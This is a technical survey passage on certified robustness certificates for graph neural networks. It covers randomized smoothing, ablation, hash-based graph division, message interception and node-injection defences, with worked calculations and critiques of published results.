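The smoothing certificate was also compared with two older certificates, each designed for a single architecture. It did slightly better than a GCN certificate for word changes on deletions, and worse on additions. It covered significantly more than a certificate for the PageRank-based model in a test limited to 50 nodes and edge deletions. The PageRank certificate ran for more than 12 hours on edge additions under a global budget. These comparisons are only approximate, because the older certificates apply to the base classifier, while smoothing certifies a different model built from it.

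### Attacks on edges and words together

An attacker on a social network might change both the links and the text of a post. The simplest joint certificate puts all the binary entries into one vector, but then the edges and words must share flip probabilities and budgets. Bojchevski and colleagues keep these separate by forming one set of groups for the edges and another for the words, and pairing every edge group with every word group. Since the two kinds of noise are independent, the probability of a pair is the product of its two groups' probabilities, and its likelihood ratio is the product of their likelihood ratios.

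A budget of five edge changes and ten word changes needs 6 × 11 = 66 pairs, which a program can sort by ratio and fill almost instantly. The same construction works for three or more kinds of data, but each added kind multiplies the number of combinations. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses these paired groups to certify the predictions for many nodes at once.

The joint experiment on Cora-ML used p_plus = 0.00002 for both edges and words, with p_minus = 0.4 for edges and 0.6 for words. This noise adds about 79 false edges to the whole graph and deletes about 3,200 real ones. The results were slightly worse than for attacks on edges or words alone, and additions were again especially hard to certify. Additions are hard because an added edge survives in 60% of the copies but almost never appears by chance. Under the two-class rule, a single addition therefore needs a vote share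 above 0.99998, while four deletions need only about 0.987.

### Images and molecules

On black-and-white MNIST digits, Bojchevski and colleagues compared a flip probability of 0.2 for all pixels with p_plus = 0.1 and p_minus = 0.2. The second setting certified considerably more images against deleted pixels and about as many against added ones. The smoothed classifier must have had higher vote shares under the second setting, because equal flips certify at least as many changes at the same vote share. This follows because adding further random flips to the unequal ones reproduces the equal-flip noise exactly. The vote shares were higher because the noisy images contained fewer false ink pixels.

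The choice of probabilities also depends on the size of the graph. For MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, smoothing with p_plus = 0.2 and p_minus = 0.4 certified a high share of the compounds against both additions and deletions. A molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds has 153 pairs of atoms, so this noise adds about 27 false bonds. The same p_plus would add almost 800,000 edges to Cora-ML.

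### Certificates against backdoor attacks

In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts a small pattern of edge changes, called a trigger, into some of the training graphs. The model learns to react to the trigger, and the attacker later adds it to a test graph to get the desired answer. *Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks* (Kato, Meguro and colleagues, 2025) applies noise with two flip probabilities to this problem. It doesn't cite Bojchevski and colleagues, who introduced the same noise five years earlier.

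The method draws 50 training graphs at random, adds noise to them and trains a GCN on the result. It repeats this 1,000 times, and each model votes on its own noisy copy of the test graph. Many samples contain few poisoned graphs, and the noise disrupts the triggers in those that are drawn. The certificate holds up to a given number of poisoned training graphs and a given number of flips in each graph.

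Kato and colleagues compared this with an adapted version of BagFlip, an earlier certificate with equal flip probabilities. They chose the probabilities in steps of 0.1, using a smaller run of 100 models. The best equal flip probability was 0.4 on all four collections of molecules. The last two columns show the average number of poisoned training graphs that the certificate covers when the attacker changes one entry per graph.

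| Data set | Best p_plus | Best p_minus | Equal flips | Separate flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.2 | 0.7 | 34.1 | 81.7 |
| DHFR | 0.7 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 71.4 |
| NCI1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| AIDS | 0.4 | 0.5 | 198.1 | 423.3 |

On AIDS, certified accuracy was still about 80% with all 500 training graphs poisoned. When the attacker could change only the test graph, the average number of certified flips rose from 11.9 to 36.4 on MUTAG and from 0.2 to 1.4 on NCI1.

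Sparsity doesn't explain these gains. On DHFR and NCI1, the best noise joins most of the unconnected pairs of atoms and keeps most of the real bonds, the opposite of what seems suited to a sparse graph. In all four selected settings, p_plus and p_minus add up to 0.9, the closest the search could get to 1. At a sum of 1, the noisy copies contain no information about the edges. Equal probabilities in steps of 0.1 could only reach a sum of 0.8. On AIDS, the selected probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, and an equal probability of 0.45 might have done just as well.

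The models may also have ignored much of the bond structure and relied on the node features, which the attacker in these experiments can't change. The experiments don't rule this out, because they don't include a model that ignores edges for comparison.

The method also has a problem with attacks that mix additions and deletions. Its radius counts total flips, so it has to hold for the worst division between the two. To save time, Kato and colleagues check only the division that maximizes a certain factor in the likelihood ratio. With unequal probabilities, that division always consists entirely of additions or entirely of deletions, and it is not always the worst one. For the setting worked out above, with p_plus = 0.01 and p_minus = 0.6, the rule selects deletions and gives a radius of seven, although the radius over all divisions is two. If the experiments followed the rule as printed,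 the results for separate flips may be too high. The results for equal flips are unaffected, because the division makes no difference there.

It is also unclear how best to combine sampling with noise. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* combines random sampling of the training data, feature noise and random label flips in a single certificate. This certificate too needs thousands of trained models, and the paper's authors say they don't yet have a good understanding of the trade-off between sampling fewer examples and adding more noise to each.

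## Hiding or dividing the graph instead of flipping entries

After random flips, the base classifier can't tell false entries from true ones. Hiding most of the entries and leaving the rest unchanged avoids this problem. Levine and Feizi (2019) developed this approach for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. For each copy, the program keeps k of the input's d entries, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a symbol for "unknown". A base classifier trained on such copies then votes as before.

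### The chance of missing every attacked entry

Suppose an attacker changes r entries. If none of them is among the k entries kept, the clean input and the attacked input produce exactly the same copy, and the base classifier casts the same vote. There are C(d, k) ways to choose the entries, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid every attacked one, so a copy misses the whole attack with probability

C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

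Call the remaining probability Δ. The attack can change votes only on these copies, so it lowers the vote share by at most Δ. The class keeps its majority if

p_A − Δ > 1/2.

Levine and Feizi also give a multi-class version, which requires p_A − Δ to exceed p_B + Δ, where p_B is the upper bound on the runner-up class's share.

The graph of four papers used earlier has six pairs. If the program keeps two of them, there are 15 possible copies, and 10 of these leave out any given attacked pair. Δ is therefore 1/3, so certifying one flip requires a vote share above 5/6. With two attacked pairs, only six copies leave out both, so Δ is 0.6 and no vote share is high enough to certify two flips.

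On a large graph, the chance of missing all r flipped entries is very nearly (1 − κ)^r, where κ = k/d is the fraction of entries kept. Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate holds only if this chance is above one half. With κ = 0.2 it is 0.51 for three flips and 0.41 for four, so the certificate can never cover more than three flips.

Keeping fewer entries raises this limit but makes each copy harder to classify. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi got the best balance by keeping 45 of the 784 pixels. Accuracy was 96.7%, and the median image was certified against eight changed pixels. Keeping only five pixels reduced accuracy to 32%. Keeping 100 raised it to 98.8%, but the median certificate shrank to four pixels. An attack on the 45-pixel model had to change 31 pixels in the median case, so the true robustness may be well above the certificate.

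### Hidden entries compared with flipped ones

The median certificates of Lee and colleagues, whose noise replaces values at random, were four pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet. Ablation reached eight pixels on MNIST and 16 pixels on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to how much a noisy copy reveals about the original. They compared the two kinds of noise at the size of an ImageNet photograph, using settings where both need a vote share of 0.596 to certify one change. Both kinds of copy keep roughly a tenth of the values, but an ablated copy carries about 116,000 bits of information and a randomized copy about 51,000, because the ablated copy shows which values are genuine.

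This advantage depends on each value having 256 possible levels. For a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, bit-flip noise preserves more information than ablation. To certify two flips at a vote share of 0.99, bit-flip noise needs a flip probability of 0.124, which leaves 0.46 bits of information per entry. Ablation has to hide 71% of the entries, which leaves 0.29 bits per entry.

Ablation also preserves more information than flipping when the graph is sparse, so that most entries are zero. If we treat the node pairs in Cora-ML as independent, a copy with flipped entries carries about 17,000 bits of information about the graph, and an ablated copy carries about 24,000. Flipping adds hundreds of thousands of false edges, while ablation adds none.

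### Small inputs and lists of likely classes

In their work on top-k predictions, Jia and colleagues tightened the ablation certificate by using the finite number of possible copies. In the four-paper graph, a vote share has to be a multiple of 1/15. If sampling shows that the share is at least 0.81, it must be at least 13/15, or 0.867, which is enough to certify one flip, whereas 0.81 is not. They prove that the resulting radius is tight. On Cora-ML, the number of possible copies has more than 850,000 digits when κ is 0.2, so the rounding has no practical effect.

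They also certify that a class stays among the k most popular, where k now counts classes instead of entries. For the class to drop out of the top three, three rivals have to overtake it, and they must share the votes that the attacker can change. Suppose a class has half of the votes, its three closest rivals have 20%, 15% and 10%, and the program keeps 5% of the entries. The certificate guarantees the class first place after three changes, but not after four. After five changes, the class still has at least 27% of the votes and the three rivals together have at most 68%. That is too little for all three to overtake it, so the class stays in the top three.

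For lists of more than one class, Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can extend the radius by more than one change without assuming something about the base classifier, so they call the certificate "almost tight".

### What "unknown" means for an edge

Levine and Feizi distinguish unknown pixels from black ones by storing a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and an unknown pixel as (0, 0), which no real pixel can equal. In text, a mask symbol can mark an unknown token. An adjacency matrix has no spare value for an unknown entry, because 0 already means that there is no edge between two nodes.

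The same encoding would turn the graph into two matrices, one for known edges and one for known non-edges. For Cora-ML with κ = 0.2, these would hold about 1,600 edges and 788,000 non-edges. An ordinary graph neural network does not use the second matrix, and storing it loses the benefit of sparsity. On MNIST, filling hidden pixels with the average grey worked almost as well as this encoding, because few real pixels have that shade. But the average entry in Cora-ML's adjacency matrix is 0.002, and filling every hidden pair with that value would again create weighted links between most pairs of nodes.

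The simplest choice is to write 0 for every hidden pair. This gives practically the same copies as deletion-only noise with p_minus = 1 − κ. The classifier can no longer distinguish a hidden pair from a known non-edge, but on a sparse graph this loses little information. On Cora-ML, the copies keep about 88% of their information when the marks for hidden pairs are removed.

Removing the marks also improves the certificate. With κ = 0.2 and a vote share of 0.99, marked copies certify three flips of any kind. Without the marks, the limit rises to the 17 deletions found earlier for deletion-only noise, or to three additions and three deletions together. If the attacker deletes an edge, a fifth of the marked copies show that pair as a known non-edge, which never happens in copies of the clean graph. A hostile classifier can use this to detect the attack. Without the marks, hidden pairs are also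 0, so a deleted edge looks the same as a hidden one. An added edge is visible in a fifth of the copies either way, so additions are no easier to certify.

### Dividing the graph with a hash function

Dividing the graph in a fixed way removes the small chance of error that comes with a guarantee based on random samples. GNNCert, published in 2024, does this for classifying whole graphs. As Li and Wang (2025) describe it in *AGNNCert*, the program feeds the names of two nodes into a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The remainder after dividing that number by T determines which of T groups the pair belongs to. Each group forms a subgraph with all the nodes but only that group's edges, and the base classifier's prediction on each subgraph counts as one vote.

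The group depends only on the pair's names, not on whether it has an edge, so adding or deleting an edge changes exactly one subgraph. In the worst case that subgraph's vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If c_A and c_B are the vote counts of the two classes, the certificate covers

M = ⌊(c_A − c_B) / 2⌋

changed edges, after subtracting one from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up. With 30 subgraphs, 22 votes for the winner and five for the runner-up, the lead is 17 and M is eight. The program counts every vote, so no confidence level is involved.

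GNNCert can also divide the node features into groups. To cover changes to edges and features together, it combines every edge group with every feature group, so one changed edge affects many subgraphs. AGNNCert, Li and Wang's method, avoids this by relying on how a graph neural network passes information. A node without edges can't influence any other node, so changing a node's features affects other nodes only in the subgraphs that contain its edges. On PROTEINS, a collection of protein graphs, AGNNCert covered up to 15 edge and feature changes combined, compared with seven for GNNCert. For edge changes alone, AGNNCert's edge-based version produces the same subgraphs and certificate as GNNCert. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) applies the scheme to explanations of a prediction as well as to the prediction itself.

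A fake account with hundreds of links could still change hundreds of subgraphs. AGNNCert therefore has a second version, which replaces each edge with two arrows and assigns all the arrows leaving a node to the same group. However many links an attacker gives a new node, its messages reach the others in only one subgraph, so it can change only one of their votes. (Smoothing methods get a similar effect by randomly dropping all of a node's messages.)

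The argument concerns a node's influence on other nodes. When discussing a related method in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that every node appears in all the subgraphs. If an attacker rewrites the words of the paper being classified, every vote can change, so the guarantee for node classification can't cover that attack.

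### How much of the vote uses the edges

Li and Wang tested AGNNCert on four graphs for node classification and four collections for graph classification. They report certified accuracies of about 70% for node classification with 200 changes and about 60% for graph classification with 10 changes. Without an attack, the edge-based version reached 70% on Cora-ML, compared with 73% for an ordinary graph convolutional network. Different hash functions gave almost the same results.

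Covering 200 changes requires a lead of 400 votes, and therefore at least 400 subgraphs. The version of Cora-ML in these experiments has 8,416 edges, so each subgraph would contain about 21. An average paper has fewer than six links, so in at least 394 of the 400 subgraphs it would have no links and would be classified by its own words alone.

Gosch and colleagues tested edge-blind networks, which read only the words and so ignore every edge change. These networks reached 74% accuracy on Cora-ML, 70% on CiteSeer and 73% on PubMed. Li and Wang also used these graphs, but the versions and data splits differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, a certified accuracy of 70% at 200 changes isn't evidence that the classifier uses the citations safely. New nodes and changes to other papers' words can't affect an edge-blind network at test time either.

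Whole-graph classification raises a similar question. Certifying a prediction against ten changes takes at least 20 subgraphs. The average molecule in the AIDS dataset has 16 bonds, so each subgraph gets less than one bond on average. A classifier could still do well by counting the atoms of each type.

### Poisoned training graphs

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to training. Its method, PGNNCert, splits every training graph into S subgraphs and trains a separate classifier on each group of subgraphs. A poisoned edge changes the training data of only one classifier. The others stay the same as long as training is deterministic, with the same starting weights and the same order of steps each time. The lead in the vote then determines how many altered classifiers the prediction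 can withstand.

For node classification, the node-based version counts a changed edge as two changes during training but only one at test time. A changed edge alters one arrow in each direction, and the two arrows may belong to different groups. At test time, only one of them can affect the vote on a given node. During training, either can change a classifier's weights and hence its vote on any node. With 60 subgraphs on Cora-ML, PGNNCert's certified accuracy was 58.8% at a budget of 25, which is enough for 25 injected nodes but only 12 changed edges.

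Li and colleagues compared PGNNCert with bagging, an earlier method that trains many models on random samples of the training data. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent on two protein datasets for different numbers of changed edges.

| Data set | Method | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Bagging | 75.6 | 20.5 | 0 | 0 |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, groups of edges | 74.4 | 51.8 | 26.0 | 0 |
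| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, groups by node | 77.8 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 0 |
| DD | Bagging | 78.5 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | PGNNCert, groups of edges | 79.2 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 6.3 |
| DD | PGNNCert, groups by node | 77.1 | 34.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The improvement over bagging is large, but the table doesn't include an edge-blind model for comparison. Gosch and colleagues made that comparison for node classification, running PGNNCert's published code with 60 groups formed by node. On every graph they tried, PGNNCert's certified accuracy against edge changes was lower than an edge-blind network's, so they call these guarantees vacuous. This criticism doesn't apply to poisoned features, because an edge-blind network also learns from the features of its training nodes.

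### Filling in the sparse groups

The underlying method works well for images because there is enough training data to divide. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Gosch and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels when the training set is divided into 1,000 groups. In their own experiments, Cora-ML has only 843 training labels. Dividing them into 80 groups leaves each classifier with about ten labels for seven topics, and accuracy drops from 79% to about 40%. When they divided the edges instead, accuracy fell below that of the edge-blind network once there were about 30 groups.

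The remedy, ST-GPA, adds each classifier's guesses to its group's data. When the labels are divided, ST-GPA first spreads the known labels along the edges, then trains a network and adds its most confident predictions as further labels. When the edges are divided, it trains a first network on each sparse subgraph, links the pairs of papers that this network most confidently assigns to the same topic, and trains a second network on the result. ST-GPA makes each group's guesses without using the other groups' data, so a poisoned edge or label still affects only one classifier and the certificate remains valid.

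With this addition, the method scales to 800 groups on Cora-ML and can certify predictions against up to 400 changed edges. Accuracy without an attack returns to 70–80% in most tests, and certified accuracy stays above the edge-blind baseline for part of the range.

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the citations. With 800 groups, each subgraph has about ten real edges, so the added links must come almost entirely from the papers' words and the training labels. A network given the same kind of added links but no citations would be immune to poisoned edges. Gosch and colleagues compare their method with an edge-blind network that doesn't get such links, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the added links.

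Adding links between similar papers also assumes that linked papers tend to share a topic. On artificial graphs, the method began to help when about 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class. If the attacker can poison both labels and edges, the smaller citation graphs allow only about ten groups, and the certificate has hardly any value even against a single change.

### Samples and fixed groups compared

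Unlike ablation, using fixed groups gives a guarantee that holds with certainty, and the program never has to abstain because a vote is close. But the hash function makes the result depend on the nodes' identifiers. Li and Wang note that this is a problem when comparing two pieces of software, because an attacker can rewrite the code so that many nodes get new identifiers.

Certification with fixed groups is much faster at test time. On Cora-ML, AGNNCert took about 7 seconds to certify the test nodes, while a smoothing method that randomly drops nodes and edges took 1,658 seconds with 50,000 samples. On PubMed, the times were 45 seconds and nearly 17 hours, compared with 0.02 seconds for an ordinary network without a certificate. Poisoning certificates take longer because every group needs its own trained classifier. Gosch and colleagues measured 1.9 seconds per group on Cora-ML with as many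 added links as real ones. At that rate, 800 groups would take about 25 minutes one after another, although they can also run in parallel.

Each vote can use somewhat more of the graph under ablation than under division into fixed groups. The table gives the largest share of node pairs that a single vote can use and the average number of real links this leaves each paper in Cora-ML. The figures assume a vote share of 0.99 for ablation and a unanimous vote among 2r + 1 groups for division.

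| Flips certified, r | Pairs seen, ablation | Links per paper | Pairs seen, fixed groups | Links per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2.8 | 33% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.6 | 20% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.7 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 0.4 | 4.8% | 0.3 |
| 25 | 2.7% | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0.1 |

Fixed groups need smaller subgraphs than ablation because an attacker can place each of r flips in a different group and change r votes. Under ablation, some random copies contain several attacked pairs, but each copy still casts only one vote. With either method, certifying against five flips leaves the average paper with less than one link in the subgraph used for each vote.

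## Noise shaped to the graph and the attacker

Apart from the difference between edges and non-edges, the noise described so far is the same for all node pairs. Its certificates must hold even if the classifier depends heavily on any one pair and the attacker can flip all pairs equally easily. But in practice, a few bonds may decide how a molecule behaves, a distant node has little influence on a prediction, and someone who registers fake accounts controls only the links of those accounts. Noise designed around such differences can protect better against likely attacks.

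### Different noise for different regions

Osselin, Kenlay and Dong, in *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification*, divide the node pairs into regions and flip each pair in region i with probability p_i, whether or not it is an edge. They call this noise anisotropic, meaning that it is stronger in some directions than in others. The certificate covers attackers who make at most r_1 flips in region 1, r_2 in region 2 and so on.

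The calculation again sorts the noisy graphs into groups. Let q_i be the number of attacked entries in region i where a noisy graph differs from the clean one. The likelihood ratio is the product, over all regions, of

((1 − p_i)/p_i)^(r_i − 2q_i).

With two regions there are (r_1 + 1)(r_2 + 1) groups, and the worst classifier fills them in decreasing order of this ratio, as before.

Osselin and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs with 20 nodes. Ten of the nodes form a motif that determines the class, either a cycle or a complete graph. The other ten form a random graph that has nothing to do with the class. The best settings included a flip probability of 0.02 in the motif and 0.45 in the random half. The two-class rule then requires these vote shares:

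| Flips in the motif | Flips in the random half | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 45 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9998 |

The random half has only 45 pairs, so a vote share of 0.91 is enough to certify the prediction against any change to it. Certifying against a single flip in the motif requires a higher share. With these probabilities, Osselin and colleagues certified every test graph against one flip in the motif and 45 in the random half at the same time. With equal flip probabilities, they could certify every test graph against only one flip. Raising the flip probability in the motif to 0.2, with 0.45 elsewhere, hides the class and reduces accuracy to 50%, no better than chance.

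The comparison of 46 flips with one is slightly unfair, however, because the one-flip certificate covers a flip anywhere in the graph, while the 46-flip certificate doesn't cover even one added edge between the two halves. The method adds no noise to the 100 pairs that connect the halves, and a classifier can read noise-free entries perfectly.

The user also has to choose the regions without relying on anything the attacker can change. In a test on the MUTAG molecules, Osselin and colleagues put the existing bonds in one region, with a flip probability of 0.4, and all other pairs of atoms in another, with a flip probability of 0.2. Their certificate assumes that the regions stay the same after the attack, but a program that receives an attacked molecule can't tell which bonds were there originally. The published results are hard to explain. They show certificates for up to nine added bonds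 but only two deleted ones, although heavier noise on the bonds should protect at least as well against deletions. Some of the labels or settings may be wrong.

### Intercepting messages from attacked nodes

In a graph neural network, a node can influence a prediction only by passing its features along edges. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) uses this to protect against an attacker who controls a few nodes and can rewrite all their features. On Cora-ML, such an attacker can change all 2,879 word entries of each paper they control. A certificate that counts changed words can cover this attack only if its budget is in the thousands.

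For each noisy copy, the program deletes each edge with probability p_d. It also replaces all of each node's features, with probability p_a, with a fixed list of numbers learned during training. If no message from a node the attacker controls reaches the target, the base classifier gives the same answer as on the clean graph. So the attack can lower the vote share by at most Δ, the probability that any such message arrives. As with the ablation of single entries, the class keeps its majority if p_A − Δ > 1/2.

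A message from node w arrives if the program hasn't hidden w's features and every edge survives on at least one path from w to the target. A path of length L survives with probability (1 − p_d)^L. A network with k layers passes messages along at most k edges, so longer paths don't count. Treating the paths as independent gives the bound

Δ_w ≤ (1 − p_a) · [1 − Π (1 − (1 − p_d)^L)],

where the product runs over all paths from w to the target with at most k edges that visit no node twice. For networks with one or two layers, this bound is exact. For several controlled nodes, the program takes the nodes with the largest Δ_w and uses

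Δ ≤ 1 − Π (1 − Δ_w).

Scholten and colleagues used p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794 in one of their experiments on Cora-ML. For a network with two layers and a vote share of 0.99, these settings give:

| Nodes under the attacker's control | Chance that one node's message arrives | Nodes covered |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.21 | 1 |
| Direct neighbours, one path each | 0.14 | 4 |
| Two steps away, one path each | 0.10 | 6 |
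| Two steps away, two paths each | 0.15 | 4 |

Nodes three or more steps away can't affect the target. If the attacker may choose the target and its direct neighbours, the certificate covers three nodes in total.

Scholten and colleagues call the certificate "gray-box" because it uses some knowledge of the model. The calculation uses the graph, the number of layers and the fact that information travels only along edges. It doesn't use the learned weights, so it works for graph convolutional networks, attention networks and many others.

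The certificate improves when the graph has fewer paths. In preprocessing, Scholten and colleagues cut the number of directed edges in Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606. This considerably increased the share of papers certified against attacks from two steps away, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. They assume the attacker acts after preprocessing and can't influence which edges are removed.

The certificate also needs few samples, because the radius has an upper limit however high the vote share is. With p_a = 0.85 and no edge deletion, the radius cannot exceed four nodes, since 0.85⁵ is below one half. Once the estimated vote share is high enough to reach the limit, more samples don't help. With p_d = 0.3 and p_a = 0.85, about 2,000 samples were enough for Cora-ML, which took 17 seconds. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million samples and up to 25 minutes.

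Heavy ablation often hides the target's own words, which are usually the best evidence of its topic. Scholten and colleagues therefore tried a skip connection, which runs the same network again on the unhidden features, without any edges, and adds each node's result to its result from the noisy copy. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness against attacks from two steps away, but it gives up the guarantee for attacks on the target itself.

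Added edges are harder for this method to handle because the bound counts the paths in the known graph, and a new edge creates new paths. So the certificate covers rewritten features but not arbitrary new edges. It can cover inserted nodes only if the user knows where they would attach.

### Adding noise to randomly chosen nodes

Hiding a whole node protects against any change to its features, but it removes more information than necessary if the attacker can change only some of them. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* considers an attacker who controls at most r nodes and can change their features only by a limited amount. In every copy, the method selects each node with probability p and adds noise only to the selected nodes. It also adds a column to the feature table marking the selected nodes.

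This column makes the certificate simple. If the selection misses an attacked node, that node's features appear without noise, and a hostile classifier can see whether the attack has happened. The probability of missing at least one attacked node is

Δ = 1 − p^r.

In the worst case, the winning class gets every vote from these copies on the clean graph and none on the attacked graph. In the remaining copies, all the attacked nodes have noise, so an existing certificate for that noise applies. The program gives it the adjusted vote share

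(p_A − Δ)/(1 − Δ),

and multiplies the share it guarantees by 1 − Δ. If the result is above one half, the prediction is safe.

The inner noise can be almost any kind that acts on each entry independently and already has a certificate. Suppose p = 0.81, one of the better values for Cora-ML, and the attacker controls one paper. A vote share of 0.99 becomes an adjusted share of 0.988, and the inner certificate has to guarantee more than 0.617 instead of 0.5. If the inner noise deletes each word with probability 0.8, the certificate covers 15 deleted words in the attacked paper. With the same noise on every paper, it covers 17 deleted words anywhere in the graph. The guarantee is slightly weaker when only some papers get noise, but about a fifth of the papers then keep all their words in each copy.

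If the nodes have real-valued features such as temperatures, the inner noise can be Gaussian. The radius is then

R = σ · [Φ⁻¹((p_A − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − Δ)))].

For one attacked node, this gives 1.95σ at the same settings, compared with 2.33σ when all nodes receive noise. For three attacked nodes it gives 0.52σ, and for four it gives no certificate, because the chance of selecting all four is below one half.

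Two older methods are special cases of hierarchical smoothing: ordinary smoothing selects every node, and ablation hides the selected nodes completely. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* compares all three on Cora-ML with a graph attention network, for an attacker who deletes up to 40 words from one paper, where the average paper has 51. Ordinary smoothing kept accuracy high but certified fewer papers, while ablation certified more at lower accuracy. The hierarchical method reached better combinations of accuracy and certification than either. A similar test with Gaussian noise, against changes to three pixels in CIFAR-10 images, had the same outcome. The experiments certify against changes to features, not edges, although the framework could in principle add noise to edges too.

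### Injected nodes

An attacker who creates fake accounts adds nodes, features and links to the graph at once. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call this a graph injection attack in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*. In their threat model, the attacker adds up to ρ nodes, each with arbitrary features and at most τ edges. Many published attacks keep within such a limit, because a new account with hundreds of links would be easy to spot.

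A certificate for added edges can already cover this attack if the user imagines ρ unconnected nodes in the clean graph and certifies the prediction against ρ · τ added edges. But deletion-only noise has to delete almost every edge to certify against that many additions. For ten nodes with five edges each, the deletion probability p_e has to exceed 0.986, which leaves the average paper in Cora-ML with fewer than 0.1 links.

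Lai and colleagues therefore also delete nodes, each with probability p_n. Deleting a node removes all its edges at once. A new edge disappears if the program deletes the edge itself or the node at either end. The probability that every injected node ends up isolated is

p̃ = (p_n + (1 − p_n)(p_e + p_n − p_e · p_n)^τ)^ρ.

An isolated node can't influence any other, so the prediction is safe if

p̃ · (p_A − p_B + 1) > 1.

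With two classes this means that p̃ · p_A has to exceed one half. For five edges per injected node and a vote share of 0.99, the formula gives:

| Node deletion p_n | Edge deletion p_e | Chance of isolating one injected node | Injected nodes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.590 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.962 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.990 | 70 |

Node deletion also limits the damage from a node with many links. With p_n = 0.9, the certificate covers six injected nodes even if each can link to the entire graph.

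In experiments on Cora-ML, Lai and colleagues allowed five edges per injected node. Edge deletion alone was 80.9% accurate without an attack but couldn't certify any paper against three injected nodes. Their own method was 73.5% accurate without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 72.9% against ten injected nodes. Its certificates covered about 100 injected nodes on average.

These results look less impressive given how little the votes depend on the graph. With p_n = 0.9 and p_e = 0.8, only about 16 of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges survive in a typical copy. More importantly, the noise deletes all of the target paper's links with probability p_n. A graph convolutional network then classifies the paper from its own words alone and always returns the same class. If p_n is above one half, that class has the majority whatever the rest of the graph looks like. Injected nodes therefore can't change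 the smoothed classifier's answer, however many there are, but the real citations can't affect it at test time either.

Lai and colleagues report useful certificates at test time for p_n and p_e above 0.7, so this argument applies to their best results. They recognize the danger and report only settings where the smoothed classifier is more accurate than a network without edges. Any such advantage must come from training, where the citations can still affect the learned weights.

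#### Injected nodes in the training data

The same noise can protect against nodes that an attacker injects before training. For this, the program trains a separate model on each noisy graph and takes a vote over their predictions. Because each model learns from different edges, the predictions for an isolated paper can now differ.

Lai and colleagues tested two versions, both of which leave isolated nodes out of training. The "include" version still lets a model vote on a paper that is isolated in its copy. In the "exclude" version, the model abstains, so every vote comes from a copy in which the paper has at least one link. The certificate for this version needs a further assumption, that the attacker adds no more edges to a paper than it already has. The table gives certified accuracy on Cora-ML in per cent, by number of injected nodes:

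| Method | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge deletion only | 83.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bagging | 74.4 | 35.4 | 16.3 | 0 |
| Node and edge deletion, include | 77.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 35.1 |
| Node and edge deletion, exclude | 81.9 | 66.6 | 58.7 | 55.4 |

The exclude version's results are more convincing than the test-time results, because its votes can't come from a paper's words alone. But with p_n = 0.9 and p_e = 0.1, the average paper has a link in only about 4% of the copies, so only about 40 of the 1,000 trained models vote on it. Lai and colleagues found that using more models left fewer papers without a reliable majority.

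They also ran an injection attack, HAOGIA, which optimizes the new nodes' features and edges and is designed to keep them inconspicuous. At the same noise settings, the exclude version classified 77.8% of the papers correctly after ten injected nodes and 76.2% after 50, while its certified accuracy was 53.3% for ten nodes and 2.1% for 50. An ordinary graph convolutional network fell from 81.6% without an attack to 76.4% with 50 injected nodes. So this attack did limited damage even without a defence, and the smoothed model's certified accuracy at 50 nodes is far below its accuracy under the attack. A stronger attack might close part of that gap.

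Fake accounts are especially common in recommender systems, where users and items form the nodes and ratings form the edges. Lai and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens-100k, which contains about 100,000 ratings by 943 users. They measured the share of a user's ten recommendations that provably still match the user's later choices despite the fake users. With three fake users of up to ten ratings each, the share was 8.1%, compared with 5.6% for PORE, an earlier certificate for recommender systems. Neither method guarantees much against ten fake users, where the shares were 1.8% and 1.5%.

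### One attacked graph for all predictions

The certified accuracies given so far for node classification assume that the attacker can spend the whole budget on each node separately. But a real attacker has to submit one graph, and the flips that change one prediction may have no effect on another. *Collective Robustness Certificates* accounts for this when it counts how many predictions are safe at the same time.

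Suppose 100 papers each have a prediction certified against changes to up to two words, and no prediction depends on another paper's words. An attacker who can change 30 words in total needs at least three changes to alter one prediction, so at most ten predictions can change and at least 90 must stay the same. Considered separately, the certificates guarantee nothing against this attacker, because each covers only two changes.

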